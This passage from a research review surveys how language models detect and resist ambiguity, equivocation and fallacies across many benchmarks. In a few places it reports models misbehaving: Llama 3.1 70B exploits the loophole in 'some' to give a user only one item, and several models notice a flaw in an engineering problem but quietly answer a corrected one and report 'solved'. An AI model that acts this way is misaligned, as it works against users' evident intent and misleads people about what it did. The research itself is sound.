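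The study asked four small open models, from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, whether each sentence was ambiguous. On the sentences built around ambiguous words, their average accuracy across eight prompts ranged from 27% to 49%, which is worse than random guessing. Gemma answered "yes" almost every time, so it scored 52.5% on the grammatical ambiguities, where about half of the sentences were ambiguous, but only 26.8% on the ambiguous words, where most of the sentences were unambiguous. Karamolegkou and colleagues found signs of the same bias toward "yes" in most of the models.

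The random and rhyming replacements caused the most errors for most models. Many of the original sentences are textbook examples, and the models may have learned that sentences like these are ambiguous without learning why. When asked to explain a variant, some models repeated the explanation that fitted the original.

Wu and colleagues found a similar bias in Chinese. When asked directly, the models they tested often called clear sentences ambiguous. DeepSeek-R1 was again the best, with an accuracy of 65.6% and an F1 of 62.6% averaged over the ambiguous and the clear sentences. The other seven had an average F1 between 36% and 55%. A classifier based on BERT, a far smaller language model, reached an accuracy of 94.7% after training on labelled sentences. It may partly have learned the style of the clear sentences, which annotators had written to spell out one meaning. DeepSeek-R1's F1 also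 rose to 87.0% when its prompt included similar sentences with their labels. Both results suggest that the test partly measured a model's familiarity with what the annotators counted as ambiguous.

Models did no better on a larger Chinese test. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHA-Gen, a collection of 5,712 sentences and phrases, of which 2,414 are ambiguous because of their grammar. Twelve models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families answered "yes" or "no" to whether each item was ambiguous, and they were right 43% to 63% of the time. Always answering "no" would have scored 58%. Larger and newer models were not consistently better. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually made the answers more balanced, but the task remained hard.

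Mo and colleagues read the reasoning of Qwen3-32B and describe three kinds of failure:

- Sometimes the model missed a reading altogether. One phrase can mean "the gardener who tends the garden" or "take care of the garden's gardener", and the model found only the first.
- Sometimes it blamed the wrong thing. It called a clear sentence about trusting scientific evidence ambiguous because "scientific evidence" is a broad concept, which confuses generality with ambiguity.
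- Sometimes it found both readings and then discarded one. It saw that a phrase could mean "all the damaged machinery" or "the completely damaged machinery", but decided that the phrase was unambiguous because the first reading was more natural.

Discarding the less natural reading of a word is usually sensible in conversation, but in an equivocal argument it could hide the shift in meaning. A reader who takes "law" to mean "enacted rule" might reject the premise about gravity as false and never notice that it is true in another sense.

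Even reliable warnings about ambiguity would be of limited use, because ordinary text contains so much of it that the few cases that matter would be hard to find among the warnings. Liu and colleagues used a small trained model to look for ambiguity in 200 political claims. It flagged 88.8% of the claims in which fact-checkers had described an ambiguity, but these made up only 12.4% of all the claims it flagged. Some of the others were ambiguous in ways that the fact-checkers had not mentioned. For example, one said that Donald Trump "even said, on his very first day in office, he would require" schools to allow guns, which could mean either that he said it on his first day or that he would do it then.

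All these tests asked about ambiguity or told the model that the text was ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) compares such answers with what models do by default when a user's question is ambiguous. The models could often recognise the ambiguity when asked to judge it, but by default they rarely asked what the user meant and usually answered one interpretation without mentioning the other. The paper attributes this to training that rewards accurate answers more than expressions of uncertainty.

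Some models act on an ambiguity that nobody has pointed out. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told Llama 3.1 70B to keep as many items as possible but to comply with a user who wanted "some" of them. In 318 of 480 trials, the model gave away only one item, although it could correctly identify that the user wanted more than one.

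### Signals inside the model

If models can recognise an ambiguity without mentioning it, researchers might be able to detect that recognition in the models' internal states. An internal state is a long list of numbers that a model computes for each word or part of a word as it reads a sentence. Karamolegkou and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from these states whether a sentence was ambiguous. In Llama 3 and Gemma, probes on the state at the last noun or the final punctuation mark were right at least 90% of the time from the fifth layer on. The models' own answers were much less accurate.

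This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it appears. All 142 sentences in the probe test were variants of the telescope sentence, and in most of them the last noun decides whether the sentence is ambiguous. A probe could therefore score well by separating things people see with, such as telescopes and binoculars, from other objects. The probes were right only 60% to 70% of the time at the first noun and the verb, which the model reads before the last noun. Nobody has shown that a probe trained on these sentences would recognise the ambiguity of "law".

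Other internal measures give mixed results. Wu and colleagues tested whether ambiguous sentences were less predictable to Qwen3 models than clear ones, and found no significant difference when the context was similar. They also measured how strongly Qwen3-8B favoured "yes" when asked whether a sentence was ambiguous. Rewriting the sentence to remove the ambiguity did not consistently weaken this preference. *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (2024) measures how much a model's uncertainty falls after an ambiguous question is clarified. It treats a large fall as a sign that the question was ambiguous to the model, even if the model could not say so.

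Mo and colleagues measured uncertainty by having each model translate a Chinese sentence into English 50 times and grouping the translations by meaning. If a share *p*ᵢ of the translations falls into group *i*, the semantic entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ. With natural logarithms, this is 0 if all 50 translations mean the same thing and about 0.69 if they divide evenly between two meanings. Every model had a higher average entropy for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones, but the gap was often small. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 1.61 and 1.31, so a high entropy for any one sentence is weak evidence that the sentence is ambiguous.

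The gap became smaller still after instruction tuning, which trains a model that only continues text to follow requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, it narrowed to 0.44 against 0.38. Qwen3-8B translated a Chinese phrase that can mean either "protect the owner's cat" or "the cat that protects its owner". Before instruction tuning, it gave the first meaning in 46% of its translations and the second in 36%. Afterwards, it gave the second every time. Instruction tuning may remove some of the outward signs of an ambiguity that the model had picked up from ordinary text.

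Even a reliable probe or entropy score would only suggest that a sentence is ambiguous, without naming the word or its two senses.

### Comparing two uses of a word

In the closest existing test of whether a model can track a word's sense, the model sees two sentences that contain the same word and is asked whether the word means the same in both. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, gave this task to six open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek families. One set of 2,798 pairs used 20 words, such as "bank" and "spring", that have clearly different senses. The word had the same sense in exactly half of the pairs. The table shows the six models' average errors on this set.

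| Help for the models | Changes of sense that they missed | Unchanged senses that they called different |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 44.2% |
| Written reasoning | 6.5% | 33.6% |
| A list of the word's senses | 5.7% | 37.2% |
| Both | 4.6% | 26.2% |

As in the fallacy tests, false alarms were far more common than misses. Accuracy also varied widely between models. With both kinds of help, the larger DeepSeek and Llama models were right on more than 95% of the pairs, while the smallest Mistral model was right on 61.5%. The Mistral model's accuracy rose to 82.3% when it chose a sense for each sentence separately and a simple rule then compared the two choices. The larger Llama and DeepSeek models did not improve with this method.

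A second set of 1,185 pairs used the finer distinctions of WordNet. No model got more than about 80% of these right, and written reasoning did not help on average. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model asked to explain its answer wrongly treats small differences between the contexts as different senses. For example, one model counted two senses of "club" because one sentence was about a sporting or social club and the other about a body that made administrative decisions.

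Reviewers examined 140 answers marked wrong on the finer set and judged that the model had been right in 76 of them. On the set with clearer senses, they judged it right in 39 of 120 such answers. They thought its distinction was too fine in another 32 and too coarse in none. A checker that draws overly fine distinctions would report a change in meaning when the author had only applied the word to a different example.

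The sentences in these pairs don't form an argument, so comparing them is still not the same as finding an equivocation. A model with a perfect score could tell that "law" changes meaning between the two premises about gravity, but it would also report the harmless change in "The law of gravity needs no police, but the law against speeding does".

### Words and definitions that shift over a long text

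There appear to be very few tests, if any, of whether models notice a word changing its meaning within one long document or mathematical proof. Related work studies whether a technical term's meaning changes across a body of scientific texts. *Beyond frequency measures* (2026) compares human experts' judgements of such changes with those of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, using terms from two fields, one of them astrophysics. The models' judgements were informative but too unstable to replace the experts'. The experts agreed with one another no more than they agreed with the models, so even experts have trouble telling when a term's meaning has changed.

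Writers often define their terms to prevent shifts in meaning, but this helps only if the definitions are good and stay fixed. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) concludes that models can tell when a term appears in the wrong context but cannot reliably judge its definition, and sometimes reject correct ones.

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested definitions in a way closer to philosophy. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition for each of 20 concepts, such as "A game is an activity done for fun." One copy of a model then described a case that the definition would misclassify, and another copy revised the definition to handle it. The revision could not switch to a different concept or merely list exceptions. Claude Opus 4.5 did ten rounds in each of 120 chains. In another 120 chains, Claude 3.5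 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds.

The two authors and three graduate students in philosophy judged 60 of Opus 4.5's counterexamples and accepted 32% on average. Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the same counterexamples. One of the five people disagreed with Opus 4.5 in 108 cases, and in 96 of them Opus 4.5 had accepted a counterexample that the person rejected.

The five people did not agree closely with one another either. Kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, while Opus 4.5 reached 0.42 with their majority verdict. Opus 4.5 therefore distinguishes better counterexamples from worse ones fairly well, but accepts them too readily. For example, it accepted children playing make-believe without rules as a counterexample to a definition of "game", citing psychologists and ordinary usage. Four of the five people replied that make-believe without rules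 is not a game. The dispute may itself involve two senses of "game", one that covers any play and one that requires rules.

One of the human judges noticed an ambiguity that nobody had asked about. The definition of "accuse" was "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother who tells her child, "You left the milk out again." The judge pointed out that the definition could mean saying that someone did something that is in fact wrong, or saying that they did it *and* that it was wrong. The mother clearly accuses the child only in the first sense. Whether the counterexample works therefore depends on the reading, but the other four judges gave verdicts without raising the issue.

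In the chains of 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but its accuracy, as rated by Opus 4.5, stopped improving after about two rounds. The share of counterexamples that Opus 4.5 accepted fell from 48% to 9%, so most later revisions answered objections that even this lenient judge considered invalid. Drucker and Mahowald note that human philosophers have improved their definitions over long periods, but they did not ask people to do the same task, so there is no direct comparison.

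The content of some definitions also kept changing. In the chains run by Opus 4.5, the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just know facts, appeared and disappeared about four times per chain. A long argument that took its definitions from such a process could end up using "expert" in a different sense from the one it started with, even though each revision was meant to preserve the concept.

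## Do models notice and resist fallacies when nobody warns them?

Models often fail to notice or resist fallacies when nobody warns them, at least in tests of models released up to early 2025. In role-played conversations, five of these models noticed about a third of the fallacies on average, though they caught about four-fifths when asked directly. Resistance to equivocation varied widely between models. After up to three equivocal arguments against a correct answer, DeepSeek-V3 avoided switching to a wrong one on 87% of questions and Llama 3.1 70B on only 20%. The best models of late 2026 reject impossible engineering problems without being warned, but there seems to be no published test of how they handle fallacies without a warning.

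Fallacy awareness means noticing a fallacy without being told to look for one, and fallacy resistance means keeping a correct answer after being given a fallacious argument against it. A model can have either without the other. It may identify the flaw in an argument and still accept the user's conclusion, or it may ignore the argument and repeat its earlier answer.

### Fallacies in role-played conversations

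*Beyond Detection* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures awareness with ISFallacy, a collection of short Chinese scenarios in which one character uses a fallacy on another. GPT-4-Turbo drafted the scenarios, with instructions to make each fallacy as subtle as possible, and three annotators corrected them. There are 210 scenarios for each of six types: appeal to emotion, faulty generalisation, ad hominem, straw man, red herring and false dilemma. Equivocation is not included. Varying the characters' relationships and personalities expanded these 1,260 scenarios to about 50,000.

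The model plays the character who hears the fallacy and first replies in its own words. Then an interviewer, introduced as a close friend, asks whether it would do what the speaker wants, and why. A friend asks these questions because a model might notice a fallacy but leave it out of a reply to the speaker to be polite.

GPT-4-Turbo judges whether each reply shows awareness of the fallacy. A reply counts as aware if it states that there is a fallacy, names its type or explains what is wrong with the reasoning. In one scenario, a farmer recommends a new variety of apple because customers have praised it. A reply that buying in bulk is a rational choice counts as unaware, while a reply that feedback from ten people cannot represent the whole market counts as aware, even though it never mentions a fallacy. On 1,200 samples, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts agreed well with those of human assessors (kappa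 of 0.83).

| Model | Aware in the first reply | Aware by the end of the interview | Fallacies caught when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.6% | 21.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 18.7% | 27.1% | 94.3% |
| GLM-4 | 14.0% | 31.8% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 29.4% | 38.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.0% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| Average | 22.0% | 34.2% | 80.5% |

GPT-4-Turbo caught more fallacies than any other model when asked to find them, but was second to last in conversation, the largest gap of any model. A high score on a detection test is therefore poor evidence that a model will point out fallacies while doing another task.

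### Why the gap may be smaller than it looks

Niu and colleagues contrast the 34.2% with an average of 88.5% for detection on request, but the 88.5% is an F1 score. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, they report precision and recall of 69.6% and an F1 of 82.1%. These numbers are inconsistent, because F1 equals precision and recall whenever the two are the same. The recall and F1 would be consistent if every item in the detection test contained a fallacy. Precision would then be 100%, since there could be no false positives, and a recall of 69.6% would give an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.696 ÷ (1 + 0.696), or 82.1%. The other four models' scores fit the same formula.

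The fairer comparison is with the average share of fallacies the models caught, 80.5%, though even that may overstate their ability. ISFallacy contains no sound arguments, so a model that answered "yes" every time would score 100%, and Singh's tests showed that some models lean toward "yes". For the same reason, ISFallacy can't measure how often a model raises false alarms, either when asked or in conversation.

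Some of the scenarios are also debatable. In one, a manager wants to give the most complex problems to the most experienced staff, because experienced staff handled such problems more efficiently in earlier projects. The dataset labels this a faulty generalisation that overlooks differences between projects and the need to train newcomers. Many sensible people would accept the proposal, but a model that did so without objecting would count as unaware. In another scenario, Anna offers to trade some art books for a friend's rare album and mentions that she has been having a hard time. The dataset labels this an appeal to emotion, but a friend's hard time can be a good reason to do her a favour.

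All four models with published results by fallacy type noticed appeals to emotion least often and false dilemmas most often. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, noticed 15.7% of the appeals to emotion and 51.9% of the false dilemmas. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the line between expressing a feeling and manipulating someone with it is often blurred, especially in Chinese conversation.

Disagreeing with the speaker doesn't prove that a model noticed the fallacy either. In a discussion of whether high schools should teach philosophy, one character says that people without a systematic philosophical education can hardly take a correct view of the question. The model, playing the target of this remark, kept supporting philosophy classes, but it only repeated their advantages and never noticed that the speaker had attacked its education instead of its argument. It resisted the fallacy because it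 already disagreed with the conclusion, much as people reject the argument that rivers have feet without noticing that it uses "run" in two senses.

### Personality and reasoning

Giving GPT-4-Turbo's character a personality greatly changed how many fallacies it noticed. On 540 scenarios, it noticed about 26% with no added trait, 59.6% as a "critical" character, 8.9% as a "submissive" one and 4.8% as an "insecure" one. On the full set, it noticed 38.5% in scenes of conflict but only 17.9% in scenes where the characters were looking for a compromise. So the model could recognise many more fallacies than it mentioned by default. A critical character might also object to more sound arguments, which this test could not detect.

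Training a model to reason seems to help. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share the same underlying model, but R1 had extra training for complex reasoning. R1 reached 52.7% awareness and V3 reached 37.0%. But reasoning models also tended to raise more false alarms on the joke posts that Xu and colleagues collected.

Under a stricter standard, a model had to say there was a fallacy, name it correctly, explain the error and state the condition under which it arises. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 52.7% to 36.9% under this standard, and from 36.0% to 2.1% when only its first reply counted. Hardly anyone names a fallacy in ordinary conversation, so the 2.1% is not very informative. The 36.9% is more relevant to checking arguments, where a vague objection helps the author much less than an explanation of the error.

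### Early debates without a right answer

Research on resistance began with debates between models. In July and August 2023, Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues had GPT-3.5 try to persuade either another copy of itself or GPT-4 (*How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, 2023). The claims came from both sides of 100 controversial topics in a *New York Times* debate series, such as whether it should be legal to declaw a cat. Each debate ran for up to ten rounds.

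In one condition, the persuader argued on its own. In another, a helper model rewrote its arguments to include fallacies such as ad hominem or slippery slope. GPT-4 ended up agreeing with 67% of the claims when the persuader used fallacies and 37% when it did not, compared with 37% and 29% for GPT-3.5. Payandeh and colleagues report that fallacies convinced GPT-4 69% more often and GPT-3.5 41% more often, but these rates imply increases of about 81% and 28%.

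To test whether any helper would have made the persuader more effective, a third condition used a helper that improved the arguments without being told to use fallacies. With GPT-4 as the listener, the persuader succeeded only with the fallacious helper on 28% of claims and only with the other helper on less than 1%, so help alone doesn't explain the result. But the fallacious helper's list of permitted fallacies included "false information", so it could also succeed by making things up.

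In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make the more basic objection that these topics have no agreed right answer, so a model that changes its mind may only have moved from one reasonable opinion to another. Such a study can show that arguments with added fallacies are more persuasive, but not that they led the model into error.

### Resisting fallacies on factual questions

Shen and colleagues therefore built LoFa, a benchmark of 1,952 factual questions with known answers. For each question, they chose a false claim and had models write arguments for it using each of ten fallacies, including equivocation. They tested six models, and ran the closed ones between May and July 2025.

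A conversation about the 2022 World Cup shows the procedure.

1. The model answers the question without any pressure. Asked which country will host the tournament, Llama 70B correctly chose Qatar. If a model gets this wrong, the trial ends.
2. The user states the false claim without supporting it, here that Brazil will host. Llama replied that this was incorrect. If a model accepts the bare claim, the trial also ends.
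3. The user gives up to three arguments that use the same fallacy. After each one, the model answers the original question again, and the trial stops if it switches to the false answer.

The first argument was that Brazil "hosted" the World Cup spiritually, because its fans and music create the atmosphere. Llama replied that "host" normally means the country that organises the event. The second argument was that Brazil supplied the most players. Llama kept its answer but suggested calling Brazil the "spiritual host". After the third argument, about a Brazilian network's broadcasting rights, Llama conceded that Brazil was "in a sense" hosting. When asked the original question again, it chose Brazil.

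LoFa's main score, LFR@3, stands for logical fallacy resistance after three arguments:

LFR@3 = (screened questions on which the model has not given a wrong answer after three arguments) ÷ (all screened questions)

Suppose 400 questions pass the first two steps. If the model switches to a wrong answer on 120 of them after the first argument, 50 after the second and 30 after the third, its LFR@3 is 200 ÷ 400, or 50%. An answer of "don't know" counts as resistance, so a model can score well even if it switches from correct answers to "don't know". Because of the screening, each model is also tested on a somewhat different set of questions.

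### The results for equivocal arguments

The table shows average LFR@3 across the four sources of questions. The last column averages the scores for each source, because Shen and colleagues' overall row for GPT-4 repeats eight figures from a single source.

| Model | Equivocation | Straw man | All ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4% | 43.6% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.3% | 45.4% | 70.4% |
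| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.4% | 57.0% | 77.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55.6% | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 78.1% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.8% | 85.5% | 89.4% |

Larger Llama models were better at resisting fallacies in general, but size barely helped with equivocation. The 405B model, about fifty times as large as the 8B model, scored only three points higher, and the 70B model did worse than both. Equivocation was the most effective fallacy against all three.

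The other models showed this weakness to a lesser degree. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 resisted equivocation almost as well as they resisted fallacies in general. The GPT models had more trouble with appeals to authority. On one set of questions, GPT-4 resisted 39.2% of these appeals, compared with 65.3% of the equivocations. Shen and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the GPT models too deferential to cited authorities, but they did not test this.

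The World Cup conversation suggests one explanation for Llama's results. Llama detected the change of sense, describing the user's use of "host" as unusual from the start and later praising the user's "semantic pivots". The second argument even contained the words "This equivocation redefines 'host'". Llama's mistake was to accept the new sense as a friendly compromise and then use it to answer a question asked in the ordinary sense. A model that behaves this way might explain an equivocation quite well and still adopt its conclusion.

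In both sets of equivocal arguments that Shen and colleagues print, the persuader openly proposes a new definition. In one, the persuader argues that oxygen is not the most "abundant" element in the Earth's crust because it is bound up in compounds, while true abundance means standing alone. Aristotle and Whately worried about shifts in meaning that readers do not notice. LoFa may therefore be a better test of whether models will let a user redefine a word than of whether they would catch a quiet change of meaning in a long text.

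### Invented facts in the arguments

LoFa does not separate the effect of a fallacy from the effect of false evidence. DeepSeek-R1 first invented "facts" to support each false claim, and the models that wrote the fallacious arguments could use them. For the question about the Earth's crust, it made up a "Granite Analysis Project" that supposedly found the crust to be 55.4% silicon. One appeal to authority cites a fictitious chair of the International Geological Union and a paper in a real journal.

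The screening step was meant to rule out models that would believe any falsehood, but it presents the claim without support. A model that rejects "silicon is the most abundant element" and later accepts it may have been persuaded by the bad reasoning, the fake measurements or the user's persistence. Someone who could not look anything up might reasonably become less sure after hearing of several new studies. A better control would present the same invented facts three times in an argument with no fallacy.

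The problem matters less when comparing fallacies, because the models that wrote all ten kinds of argument had the same invented facts to draw on. Llama 3.1 405B resisted eight of the other nine fallacies on at least 73% of questions, so false evidence alone is unlikely to explain why it resisted equivocation on only 29.4%. The equivocal arguments could have relied more on false evidence, but the published ones depend mostly on redefining a word.

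### The effect of step-by-step reasoning

Shen and colleagues also tested whether chain of thought makes a model more resistant, but only with GPT-4 and one of the four sets of questions. Telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised LFR@3 by 7 to 13 percentage points for most of the fallacies. The largest gain, 13.2 points, was for straw man arguments. Resistance to appeals to authority fell by 1.9 points, which is small enough to be chance.

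This test may understate the benefit of reasoning. GPT-4 was told to think step by step, but then had to choose an option without any explanation. It could reason in its replies to the persuader, but not when giving the answer that was scored. More recent models usually reason at length before answering, so the result is weak evidence about them.

### Trick questions and philosophical pressure

*RuozhiBench* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 677 trick questions with hidden fallacies, collected from a Chinese humour forum and translated into English. One is why a laptop's fan is still so loud after the user has pressed the mute button. Another is whether eating only low-calorie food can hide a person from thermal imaging, which makes more sense in Chinese, where *reliang* means both calories and heat. This second question clearly relies on equivocation, but the benchmark has no separate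 category for it.

The models, all from 2024 or earlier, were not told that the questions contained a trick. The best, Claude 3 Haiku, scored 62 out of 100, while Zhai and colleagues put human performance above 90%. Models did better on ordinary versions of the same questions, so the tricks caused at least part of the difficulty. Three other models graded the answers from 0 to 4, and two of them differed by at least two points on about half the answers, so the exact scores depend heavily on which model grades the answers. When the models only had to pick the better of two answers, Llama 3.1 70B did best, with about 78% correct, and Claude 3 Haiku got about 70%.

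PPT-Bench, from *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026), is closer to the conceptual arguments found in philosophy and AI safety. Its 90 items use philosophical ideas to challenge positions that a model would normally defend. One such position is that a commitment to avoiding harm is a stable value. The user cites Daniel Dennett's theory of consciousness to argue that the commitment is only a story told afterwards about competing processes, then asks whether the model has changed its position. Nemotron 3 Super 120B, released in March 2026, gave way at least partly on 23.3% of the items, and the much smaller Ministral 8B did so on 86.7%.

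It is unclear how many of these concessions were mistakes. Most were partial, and no model completely abandoned its position on more than 12.2% of the items. Not all of the philosophical arguments are fallacious, so a thoughtful person might also concede something. The scoring counts added hedging as a concession, even when the model keeps its conclusion. Two people who rated the same 30 replies agreed only modestly on whether the model had conceded (kappa = 0.40).

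In two small models, the single instruction that best kept answers stable told the model to distinguish a philosophical disagreement from a real change in the facts or logic behind its answer. A prompt to reason through the challenge step by step had mixed effects. Sometimes the model went over both sides at length and then moved towards the user's position. Reasoning helped GPT-4 on questions with a factual answer, but it may be less reliable on questions without one.

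### Tests of newer models

Models have become much more willing to challenge a question that makes no sense. On BullshitBench, a test of nonsense questions, models from every company accepted the nonsense at least half the time until mid-2025, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Late that year, two of Anthropic's Claude models objected more than 70% of the time. The second version of the test has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, reports that the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models were far ahead of the others among more than 80 models tested, and concludes that this ability comes from particular training choices, not from size or reasoning. That would fit the LoFa results, where a Llama model fifty times larger than another was hardly better at resisting equivocation.

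The most recent study, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (Yang and Wang, October 2026), tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was solvable, and changing a single value or assumption had made the other impossible. The instructions did not mention that a problem might be flawed, but every answer had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". These problems contain false premises rather than fallacies, but the solvable ones let the study measure false alarms, which ISFallacy does not.

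Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Opus 5 rejected 23, Opus 4.8 rejected 7, Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Models rarely rejected the 30 solvable problems, except for gpt-oss-120b, which rejected 14 because they were hard to compute by hand. Skill at mechanics doesn't fully explain the differences. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of a separate set of 25 solvable problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible problems, compared with 7 for Opus 4.8.

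Even strong models sometimes noticed a flaw without acting on it. In one problem, the calculation shows that the end of a beam lifts off its support, but the problem states that a gauge recorded it moving down. GPT-6-Astra answered "cannot solve" and pointed out the contradiction. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 mentioned it too, but then ignored the gauge, solved a corrected problem and reported "solved". Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems in the final status, although they stated the flaw in all 12 replies. In 11 of those replies, they quietly answered a corrected problem.

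Yang and Wang later retested four models from one company, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones. Asking a current model to look for faults can thus make it worse at handling sound material, as happened with older models in the fallacy tests. Equivocation may also be harder to notice than these flaws. A model can discover a contradictory gauge reading by doing the requested calculation, but no calculation reveals that an argument changes the sense of "goal" halfway through, and the model can still summarise, extend or answer the argument without noticing the change.

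## Do models commit fallacies in their own reasoning and writing?

Models commit fallacies, but how often depends heavily on the model and the task. The best models of 2025 almost never misjudged a simple syllogism, but GPT-4 found fallacies in 21% to 55% of the short arguments that three older models wrote. The only direct count of equivocation in model-written arguments seems to put the rate at about one in 200, mostly in very short texts by two small models from 2023.

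Models produce fallacies for different reasons. A model can make a mistake while trying to reason correctly, or write a fallacious argument when the user wanted a sound one. A user can also request a fallacy, in which case the model may recognise that the argument is bad.

### Judging arguments by their conclusions

People are more willing to call an argument valid when they believe its conclusion. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, give the example of arguing that some students write essays because all students read and some people who read write essays. Many people call this argument valid, but it is invalid because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. People are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors.

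The study tested human participants and models such as Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 on problems like these. Both were more accurate when logic and belief pointed to the same answer. Their main error was accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

Familiar content also helped with the Wason selection task, a puzzle about four cards that each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choices are D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 breaks the rule, but many people choose 3 instead of 7. Far more people succeed when the rule is that drinkers must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and the large version of PaLM 2 also did significantly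 better with realistic rules. Large models generally beat the human participants on this task.

By late 2025, the strongest models had almost stopped making such mistakes on simple syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, half of which used nonsense words such as "blargs". Six models scored above 95%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was correct on 100% of the items where logic and belief agreed and 99.2% of those where they conflicted.

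Weaker models had much larger gaps, up to 82.0% against 35.2% for Llama 3.2 3B. Poddar and colleagues attribute these gaps to belief, but the design of the test probably explains much of the largest one. The test counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so most items where logic and belief "agreed" were invalid, and most items where they "conflicted" were valid. The published totals imply that a model that labelled every syllogism invalid would score 78% on the agreeing items and 26% on the conflicting ones, a gap of 52 points with no sensitivity to belief. Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this, since it correctly labelled only 16.2% of the valid syllogisms. The results for the best models don't have this problem, because those models get nearly everything right, which leaves little room for any bias.

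### The erotetic theory of reasoning

People also make predictable mistakes when they have no opinion about the conclusion. The philosopher Philipp Koralus and colleagues' erotetic ("concerning questions") theory of reasoning is an attempt to explain these mistakes. In this theory, people treat some premises as questions and later premises as answers, and they stop reasoning once the question seems settled.

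*Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) illustrates the theory with a hand of cards. The hand contains at least an ace and a queen, or else at least a king and a jack. It also contains an ace. When asked what follows, most participants in several studies answered that there is a queen. That doesn't follow, because the hand could consist of an ace, a king and a jack. The theory explains the mistake in three steps.

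1. The first premise raises a question: is this an ace-and-queen hand or a king-and-jack hand?
2. The second premise sounds like an answer. The reasoner compares it with each alternative and keeps the one that shares the most statements with it. The ace-and-queen hand shares one statement ("there is an ace") and the king-and-jack hand shares none, so the reasoner drops the king-and-jack hand.
3. The remaining alternative includes a queen, so the reasoner concludes that there is a queen.

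The mistake is in the second step, because a hand with a king and a jack may also contain an ace. The reasoner could correct it by asking whether the king-and-jack hand also has an ace, which gives three alternatives: ace and queen; king, jack and ace; king and jack without an ace. The second premise fits the first two, and only one of those must include a queen. According to the theory, a conclusion is in "erotetic equilibrium" if it would still hold after any further question of this sort, and conclusions in equilibrium are logically correct.

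The same steps often give the right answer. For example, they lead from "if there is an ace, there is a king" and "there is an ace" to the correct conclusion that there is a king. The theory therefore predicts that a model trained on human text could pick up human mistakes even if most of the reasoning in that text were good. It also predicts that people will make fewer mistakes when the premises are reversed, because "there is an ace" then comes before the question it would answer. Experiments with people have confirmed this second prediction.

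In March 2023, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica gave 61 problems to three OpenAI models. When the models drew their own conclusions, the share of problems on which they produced the predicted human fallacy rose from 18% for GPT-3 to 34% for GPT-4. GPT-4 also gave more correct answers than GPT-3 (64% compared with 56%), so nearly all its mistakes were these human fallacies. The two models differed little when asked whether the fallacious conclusion followed. GPT-3 accepted it on 18% of problems and GPT-4 on 20%.

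### Human-like mistakes in 38 models

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) reports a much larger test. A program randomly varied simple reasoning patterns from Koralus's book and kept problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy, which produced 383 usable problems. It then placed each problem in one of 12 mostly fantastical settings, such as an alchemist's laboratory, so that knowledge of the subject would not help the models.

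The study tested 38 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The prompts asked what, if anything, followed from the premises. GPT-4.1 mini translated the replies into logical notation. Software then checked whether each conclusion followed and whether the theory had predicted it.

In one problem, the premises were that moon 2 either is or is not visible to the naked eye, and that either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that moon 2 is visible. This doesn't follow, because asteroid B could be the only visible one. The theory predicts this mistake, because the possibility that moon 2 is visible appears in both premises and so looks like the answer.

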